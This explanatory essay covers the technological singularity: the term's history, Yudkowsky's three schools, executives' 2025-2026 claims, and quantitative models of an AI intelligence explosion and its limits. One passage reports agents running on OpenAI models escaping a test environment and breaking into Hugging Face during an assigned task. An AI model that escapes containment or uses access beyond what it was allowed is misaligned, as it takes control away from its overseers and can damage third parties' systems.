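# The technological singularity and whether its consequences can be known in advance

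## What "singularity" means in the debate about AI

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence beyond the human level drives technological and social change. Writers usually add that change will then accelerate, that nobody living beforehand can foresee its course, or both. The word comes from mathematics and physics. It entered the discussion of technology in the 1950s, and for decades mainly science-fiction writers, futurists and a few computer scientists used it. Since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have said that the singularity is close or has begun. Whether they are right depends largely on which meaning they intend.

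### The mathematical singularity

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function has no well-defined value, often because it grows without limit on the way there. A simple case is

x(t) = 1/(T − t)

where t is time in years and T is a fixed date. Ten years before T, x is 0.1. One year before, it is 1, and one day before, it is 365. At T itself the formula calls for division by zero. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains: five years, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the ten years.

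A quantity that grows exponentially, doubling every five years, is finite on every date, however large it becomes. If it also starts at 0.1, it has reached only 0.4 when the other curve reaches infinity.

The strength of the feedback determines whether growth is exponential or reaches infinity at a finite date. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses a general equation for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the amount of knowledge, X′ is the speed of its growth, g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is exactly 1, but if φ is even slightly higher, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date (φ = 2 with g = 1 gives the curve above).

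Curves of this kind have fitted real data for long periods. Several researchers matched the size of the human population to C/(T − t), where C is a constant, and the match looked good until about 1970, when the population departed from the curve. Sandberg does not think such a failure makes the models worthless. He thinks an infinity in a growth model probably marks the point where some factor outside the model begins to matter, much as the infinities in theories of gravity mark the limits of those theories. He also complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into thinking a technological singularity must involve a real infinity, so they dismiss it as unphysical. Few people, if any, have claimed that progress will literally become infinite.

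### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The first known use of "singularity" for technological change is in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician von Neumann, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, published a year after von Neumann's death, and it mentions neither machines nor intelligence. In the preceding sentence, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so the conversation may have been about the future of human concerns in general.

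Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word with AI. He remembered first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which SF Dictionary's *Singularity* excerpts. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a writer that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

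Ten years later, Vinge (1993) turned the idea into an argument in *Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Such intelligence would make progress much faster, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, an idea he credited to the statistician I. J. Good. People would then have to discard their old models of the world. Vinge distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who he thought had meant ordinary progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, he expected more technical riches than people could ever properly absorb. He also described a future with no singularity, in which computers become very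 powerful but nobody can automate their design, hardware improvement levels off, and a golden age is also the end of progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He started from a "law of accelerating returns", which he had proposed in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a 2001 essay. Under this law, each stage of an evolutionary process yields better methods, which produce the next stage sooner. He applied it to both living things and technology. He also argued that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. When a technique such as shrinking transistors reaches its limits, Kurzweil expects a new one to replace it. He estimated that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

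Sandberg sets out the equations behind this. Technological capability V is proportional to world knowledge W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, which gives an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then lets the resources that people spend on computation grow exponentially as well. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose logarithm is an exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last, roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but the sum of that series has no limit, so the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date and Kurzweil's singularity is not a mathematical one. Sandberg finds one of the assumptions odd. If growing knowledge also made the economy richer, and the richer economy spent more on computing, the feedback would be stronger and the equations would produce a true singularity. Kurzweil considered this kind of faster growth in a discussion with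 Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but tentatively ruled it out because he thought infinite information was so unlikely.

The historical evidence for the law is weaker than one might think from the equations. Theodore Modis, a critic of the singularity idea, collected turning points in evolution and history from several sources and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Because the same events can be used to support both a slowdown and a runaway, they do little to show which is correct. Sandberg adds that recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic to people who live near them in time, which by itself makes history seem to speed up.

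Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In his version, as Kahn (2026) describes it in *Welcome to the singularity*, humanity would transcend its biological limits by merging with computers, through nanotechnology and links between brains and machines. Vinge's essay does not require such a merger, and treats links between brains and machines as one of several possible routes to the singularity.

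### Yudkowsky's three schools

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several theories. "Three Major Singularity Schools" (Yudkowsky, 2007) separated them and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim". Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, belonged to one of the schools himself.

The school of *accelerating change* holds that new technology speeds up the development of further technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. The strong form of this view holds that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponentials, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate.

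The *event horizon* school, to which he assigns Vinge, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all technology so far. It argues that once something smarter takes over that work, the future will differ in kind from what most science fiction describes. Its strong claim, the event horizon thesis, is that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. The name refers to the boundary around a black hole, inside which no signal can escape.

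The *intelligence explosion* school, associated with Good and Yudkowsky, focuses on a feedback loop. Intelligence creates technology, and if that technology can create greater intelligence, the greater intelligence can create better technology. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each fission in a runaway nuclear chain reaction triggers more than one further fission. The process then rapidly produces superintelligence (a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task) before it reaches physical limits.

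Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. It is easy to accept that the core claims support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, then a technology that raises intelligence plausibly does so more than most, and a world in which something other than human brains does the inventing would probably be strange.

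Smooth curves conflict with the event horizon thesis only when they are used to predict what comes after superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is therefore compatible with the thesis, and Vinge himself gave a range for the arrival of superhuman intelligence (2005 to 2030). But Kurzweil also describes 2045, and in his 1999 book even 2099, by which time he expects people to have merged with computers and to live indefinitely. On Vinge's view, no one can see that far. Smooth curves are also hard to reconcile with a strong intelligence explosion, because they record what human researchers achieved at human speed. If much faster minds take over the research, an extrapolation of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) to the end of the century should be far too low.

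The strong event horizon claim and the strong explosion claim also conflict, although Yudkowsky does not say so explicitly. Someone who predicts that machines will improve themselves at electronic speed until they reach physical limits is predicting a good deal about what happens after superhuman intelligence appears. The two claims are compatible only if the event horizon claim is weakened, for instance to hold that we cannot predict what such machines would do but can predict how capable they would become and how fast.

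Yudkowsky calls the event horizon the original meaning of the word. The *Omni* article supports him, but Vinge's later statements only partly support him. In 1993, and again in a 2001 interview, Vinge treated the creation of something smarter than humans as fundamental and the unknowability as a consequence. Vinge's *The Technological Singularity* (2010) likewise opens with creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". A reader can therefore accept that Vinge's event may happen but reject his view of how little anyone can know about it.

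Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature. He agrees that the three main groups are acceleration, a horizon of prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, but several of the others have different consequences. One is a *phase transition* to a new form of organisation, as when single cells became multicellular organisms. The economist Robin Hanson's history of the world economy fits this meaning. Hanson found that output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Growth was roughly steady within each era, and the transitions were quick. If Hanson is right, singularities of this sort have already happened, and growth has not accelerated continuously, as Kurzweil claims it has.

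Another meaning is the *inflexion point*, when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. One analysis of the history of physics placed it in 1925, so physics would already have passed its singularity in this sense. Yudkowsky does not count the inflexion point as a school because it has a definition but no premises or conclusion. "Singularity" can also mean a *complexity disaster*, in which growing interconnection increases both a system's benefits and its instability, until a crisis changes its dynamics. Even a prediction horizon does not strictly require superhuman minds. Sandberg cites a model by Hamacher in which prices react to supply and demand, and small uncertainties grow exponentially until ordinary chaos makes prediction impossible.

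He mentions two further distinctions that matter for recent events. A singularity may be local, meaning the rise of one system or a small group, or it may involve the whole economy. It may also unfold on the timescale of computers, of human lives or of history.

### The claims of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a slow, global singularity in a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman wrote that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI improves AI systems that are then better at making the next round of improvements. He added that this use of AI tools was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help. He predicted that people would adapt as wonders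 became routine, and wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve".

All three of Yudkowsky's schools appear in Altman's essay, where they conflict with one another. Altman writes that we have passed the event horizon, yet he forecasts systems with novel insights in 2026, robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027, and that people will still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. The forecasts could still be right, but they suggest that he uses "event horizon" to mean a point of no return rather than a limit to what people can foresee.

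The claims became blunter in 2026. In January Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, said that "we have entered the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, dates that remark to 20 May, after Google's developer conference, and reports that Hassabis regarded current AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the singularity. Kahn places the phrase in a Stanford podcast. In July agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 22 July Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in response to a message about recent advances, including the break-in. In a podcast released three days later, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity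 is already here*).

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within days in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined what they meant, and hardly anybody had asked them to. He then tried several definitions and found that the present met none of them. He thought "foothills" was the safer word.

Marcus's complaint fits Musk's posts, which are a few words long, and Altman's essay, which describes how the singularity will feel without stating what it is. It applies less well to two later statements that Kahn reports. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but the company had figures to point to. In October Jack Clark,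 a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun in 2026. Clark quoted Vinge as defining it by a pace of AI-driven science with which humans will struggle to keep up. One can check this definition, but it is much weaker than Vinge's own, since it keeps the faster progress and leaves out the superhuman intelligence that was supposed to cause it.

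### What each definition implies about the present

Infinite progress can be set aside quickly. No measured quantity has become infinite, and none of the speakers claims otherwise.

If "singularity" means accelerating change, some evidence supports the statements made in 2026. Stripe told Kahn that from January the number of companies incorporating through its service more than doubled, that new sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, and that the median new business of 2026 was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analysed US Census data and found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems. Some mathematicians expect to need months or even years to work through the papers,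 which comes close to what Clark described, at least in one field.

These changes are real, but they are weak evidence that the singularity has arrived. Stripe's figures cover only one company's customers, and a single year's jump cannot distinguish an accelerating curve from a step up to a new level. More basically, a smooth exponential looks the same at every point, so nothing on the curve marks 1 January 2026, or any other day, as a beginning. Altman's "one smooth curve" is therefore hard to reconcile with his "moment". On this definition, people have been in the singularity for centuries.

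Vinge's definition is much stricter, and by that standard the event has not happened. For a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus listed ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should be able to do. In July 2026 he credited current AI with no more than two, though the count is his own and predates the mathematical results of October. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, say that humans and machines are not climbing a single ladder, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This unevenness is evidence against the claim that machines have passed humans in every dimension, and it means that there may never be one clear day on which they do. Marcus also doubts that later generations will single out such a moment.

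The event horizon thesis has the same precondition, since it concerns the world after superhuman intelligence. If that has not arrived, nobody has reached the horizon. Someone who says we have crossed it might mean only that the next few years have become very hard to foresee. That may well be true, but the executives still publish forecasts, and Marcus does not think foresight has failed yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that a person falling into a black hole crosses its event horizon without noticing, even though the separation from the rest of the universe is permanent. If the comparison holds, the fact that life in 2026 feels normal is not evidence either way about whether we have crossed. A claim that no experience could confirm or refute is not much use for describing the present year.

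An intelligence explosion would be easier to recognise, at least in principle, because recursive self-improvement is a threshold one can check, as Shivam notes. Altman and Bostrom both cautiously describe the beginning of a loop. Altman wrote of a "larval" form, and Bostrom sees "first stirrings" in systems that still lack the ability to go on learning from experience. The strong claim holds only if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, and a report that AI helps AI researchers does not show whether this is happening.

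As Marcus points out, the merger of humans with machines that Kurzweil predicted has not happened, though Kurzweil's own date for it is still nearly twenty years away. Kurzweil has recently described the merger more loosely. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". If using a machine that people have built counts as this kind of expansion, the merger began long ago and no longer requires a connection to the brain.

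Some commentators treat the loss of human control as a test of the singularity, though it is not among Yudkowsky's three. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping a test environment would be only one part of a singularity, and that the system would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. In the Hugging Face case, the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Marcus adds that OpenAI had not put its ordinary safeguards in place. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft attributes the episode to incompetence in setting up the test environment. These are fair objections to calling the episode a singularity, but they are less reassuring about safety, since a badly contained system can do damage whether or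 not it is superintelligent.

Of these claims, Hassabis's "foothills" agrees best with the older texts. Vinge expected symptoms before the event: automation of higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas that spread faster and soon become commonplace. He would count much of what the Collisons and Clark describe as such symptoms. But "foothills" implies that a singularity will follow, and the same symptoms could appear before a phase transition of Hanson's sort, after which growth settles at a higher rate, or near an inflexion point, where progress is fastest just before it begins to slow.

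## The argument for an intelligence explosion

The intelligence explosion school argues that AI will take over the work of improving AI, creating a feedback loop. This is the usual reason for expecting a singularity to follow today's progress. People have made the argument for about sixty years, and they still dispute how much a better designer improves what it designs.

### Good's argument and his condition

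Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the case in a few sentences, which come to five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
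5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The condition in step 5 appears in the passage as quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, but the quotation in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) ends just before it. The condition does not affect whether an explosion happens, since steps 1 to 4 apply to obedient and hostile machines alike. It does limit the claim that people could stop inventing. If the machine did not explain how to control it, people would need to come up with at least one more invention, a means of control, without the machine's help.

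Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he would not guess at the principles of later ones, because machines would design them. In a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, he said that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

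Step 4 is the least supported part of the argument. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement might be smaller still. Good gave no reason to expect later improvements to be as large as earlier ones.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers, a philosopher, restated the argument so that an opponent would have to say which premise is false. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises, each with the proviso "absent defeaters":

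1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The conclusion is that AI++ will arrive before too long, again absent defeaters. The timing is loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty.

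For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce something equivalent much faster. For the second, he relies on extendible methods, which their users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software might not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

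The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Chalmers supports it with what he calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's steps are compatible with either explosive or limited growth. If each generation of AI designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, then after 49 generations the systems are more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every generation still improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

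Chalmers regards diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answers that a 10% gain in intelligence would more likely lead to breakthroughs that yield a further gain of well over 10%. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing and an average person differed relatively little in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. He also notes that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

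### A model of research that feeds on itself

A simple model makes the disputed premise easier to test. Let S be the capability of AI software and Q the total research input so far, counted in something like researcher-years. Suppose that

S = Q^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles whenever Q doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research input quadruples capability. If r is 0.5, capability doubles only when the input quadruples.

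While people do the research, Q grows as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, Q grows at a rate proportional to S, because more capable software does more research. This gives the growth equation that Sandberg discusses, with Q as the stock of knowledge and r in place of φ.

To double S, Q must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the software doing the work is now twice as productive. The time for a doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

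| Doubling of S | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings, including the first 12 months, takes about 41 months in total. With r = 1, growth is exponential, and after seven years the software is 128 times as capable as at the start, compared with 8 times for r = 0.5.

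Research becomes harder in all three cases. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson show why this need not prevent an explosion. They imagine a single AI system that writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two such systems. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and efficiency becomes infinite at eight months. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to r = 1.

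Software progress can be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which also comes partly from growing stocks of hardware. The slowdown might matter little to a society that had to deal with so much change in a year.

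### Why the curve would stop short of infinity

No real software can become infinitely capable. A pocket calculator will never match a top human expert, whatever program it runs, because each operation takes time and a task needs some minimum number of operations. The model leaves out this minimum, which is the kind of outside factor Sandberg expects to find whenever a growth model produces an infinity.

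In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) deal with this by putting a ceiling on S and reducing r by a fixed amount at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose r starts at 2 and the ceiling is ten doublings away, about a thousandfold improvement. The first doubling then takes 12 months, those near the middle take about 3.5 months each, and the last takes nearly 19. The whole climb takes six years, and the first half looks just like an explosion.

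The height of the ceiling therefore matters as much as the value of r. Davidson and Houlden think the first AI able to automate all AI research will be 6 to 16 factors of ten below the ceiling. They start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning and assume that training such an AI will take 10^28, so matching human efficiency would be a ten-thousandfold improvement (they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold). They then argue that human learning is itself inefficient. People live too briefly to use their brains' full capacity to learn, which might account for a factor of 10 to 100,000, and an expert spends at most a third of the day on relevant study. Davidson and Houlden admit that this is largely guesswork and call it a massive remaining uncertainty.

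### Thorstad on diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the third premise. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence then to grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He says that predicting such growth is an extraordinary claim, so the burden of proof lies with those who make it.

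Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved medicines in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put ever more money and labour into it, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. He thinks machines that were better researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is doing the research.

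He is right about the trend, but it does not settle whether r is above 1, and his chip example suggests that r can be very high. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it doubles about 21 times in 43 years. If that pace held while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Assuming that cumulative effort grew about as fast as yearly effort, r for chips was around 5. With r that high, automated researchers would have produced an explosion, at least until they were limited by the size of atoms and the capacity of factories. The drug figures are harder to convert into r because they count approved medicines rather than doublings.

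The chip example does not show that r stays high, and Thorstad's objections are stronger here. He objects that the comparison with Turing samples a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. The sampling objection also applies to measurements of r, which cover one period in the development of one technology, whereas the argument concerns what happens many doublings later.

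### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before machines do any of the research, by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the human effort behind it grows. The best data come from image recognition. According to Forethought, the research group Epoch found that the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

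For four other kinds of software, Epoch's central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems. Four of the five values are above 1, but they vary widely, and Forethought considers these four fields less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition. Head counts are also a crude measure of effort, because the average researcher may have become better or worse between 2012 and 2022.

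Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 and adjust it five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems.
- They raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and tools.
- They lower it to 3, because the supply of computing power for experiments would no longer be growing.
- They lower it to 1.7, because past researchers kept finding easy improvements that worked only on the larger computers of the day, and fixed hardware would bring no more of those.
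- They lower it to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen by the time AI can do all the research.

Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

This estimate is careful, but it depends more on the adjustments, which involve a lot of judgement, than on the data. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the efficiency of training is worth two doublings of research labour. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the true figure were 1, the same chain of adjustments would end at about 0.6, well within the range where progress fizzles out. The median estimate is 1.2, but the range around it is ninefold, so the question remains open.

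### Measuring intelligence

Thorstad's objection to the vagueness of "intelligence" is narrow. He accepts the concept at the outset and asks for a definition only when someone infers growth in intelligence from growth in computing. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad asks what that could mean. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

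The chess result is weaker evidence than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in odds. More generally, Chalmers noticed that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails, so the argument is interesting only for measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence.

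Chalmers also shows that the argument does not have to be about intelligence. It requires only two capacities. The first must amplify itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. The second must be one that we care about and that rises along with the first. The first might be skill at programming and the second skill at scientific reasoning. Chalmers concedes that the link between the two is an open question, since an explosion in programming skill would not necessarily bring an explosion in wisdom.

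Davidson and Houlden similarly avoid the word in defining S. Software "doubles" when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when an improvement in quality speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition is clear, but Thorstad's question now applies to how many extra copies an improvement in quality is worth, which is the same guess that could lower r from 1.2 to 0.6.

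### Bottlenecks and the supply of computing power

Thorstad's other main objection is that one slow component can hold up a whole process. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become arbitrarily fast but the rest cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chips are a plausible slow component, because making more of them requires mines, factories, machinery and power stations. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore treats software, chip technology and chip production as three separate feedback loops.

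Eth and Davidson leave factories out of the argument by considering only software, with hardware held constant. But AI researchers need computing power, or "compute", because they test their ideas by training models. If a company suddenly gained a million automated researchers, it would have no more compute for experiments than before.

How badly this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that thinking and compute matter equally at the start, and that a company then multiplies its thinking by 900 while compute stays the same. Its effective research input grows 30-fold if the elasticity is 1 and about 240-fold if it is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, the input does not even double, and adding more researchers would never make it double. So if the elasticity is below 1 and nothing reduces the compute that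 experiments need, software alone cannot sustain an explosion, even with a high r.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which they call an important assumption. Their figure of 900 comes from imagining an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden calculate that software progress would become about 15 times faster, rather than 30, because researchers working side by side partly duplicate one another's efforts.

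They compare this figure with the opinions of people who do the work. Five AI researchers, asked directly about the same scenario, gave answers that imply software progress about 10 times faster. When the interviewers asked about each source of speed-up separately, the answers implied 28 times. In other interviews, researchers thought that a tenth of their usual compute would slow them down by 40%, from which the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario derived a speed-up of 21 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easier improvements by then. (How much AI speeds up research today is a separate question, which calls for measurements and not interviews.)

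These answers are some evidence against a severe bottleneck, but they concern conditions far outside anyone's experience. A researcher can imagine working with a tenth of the compute, but 900 times as much thinking with the same machines would leave only a nine-hundredth of the compute for each unit of thought.

Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so the same machines could run more and more of them as software improves. The same reply applies to the related worry that training each new generation of AI takes months, because companies could use part of the efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden modelled this tradeoff and found that their broad conclusion still held.

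The reply works only if small experiments are informative enough. Davidson and Houlden think the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. They take some reassurance that limited compute need not prevent fast progress, because companies have never been able to run many experiments of that size, however much hardware they bought, and software improved quickly anyway. But the same premise can also support the opposite conclusion. If researchers must test ideas at the scale of the largest models, and they use each efficiency gain to make those models more powerful, the number of important experiments stays the same while the number of researchers waiting for results goes up.

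### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden used all these guesses to simulate what would happen after AI took over the research. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would pack more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would pack in more than ten. They measured this against the recent pace of progress, which came from both software and hardware. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from ChatGPT.

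Most of this speed does not come from an explosion in Good's sense. Davidson and Houlden multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) after each doubling. The simple model has p = 1, but their central assumptions imply p = 0.3 because duplicated effort and limited compute weaken the feedback. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the infinite series of doublings then takes about ten years instead of 41 months. With their central r of 1.2, each doubling is at first only about 3% shorter than the last, and r soon drops below 1 as the ceiling gets closer.

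The estimate depends mostly on the initial jump in the speed of software progress. If software improves eight times as fast as before, it makes eight years of software progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this amounts to four years of overall progress, which passes the three-year mark without any further acceleration. Someone persuaded by Thorstad that sustained acceleration is unlikely could therefore still accept most of their 60% estimate.

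The two sides are therefore not as far apart as the titles of their papers suggest. Thorstad argues against growth such as that in a model by Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Davidson and Houlden also think this is too extreme, and they do not expect progress to become thirty times faster over a year unless a radically new kind of AI appears. The two sides still disagree about how long the fast period would last. Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve by several factors of ten, whereas Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics they cite, doubt that it would improve more than tenfold.

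All these figures assume nobody slows the process down. Davidson and Houlden exclude pauses to understand new systems, make them safe or assess legal risk. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion were a lack of will and deliberate efforts to prevent it. Forethought suggests that people might put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID pandemic, and that growth could then stay close to a steady exponential. But competition discourages governments from slowing development. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that their government would not try to prevent AI that surpasses humans, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

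## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

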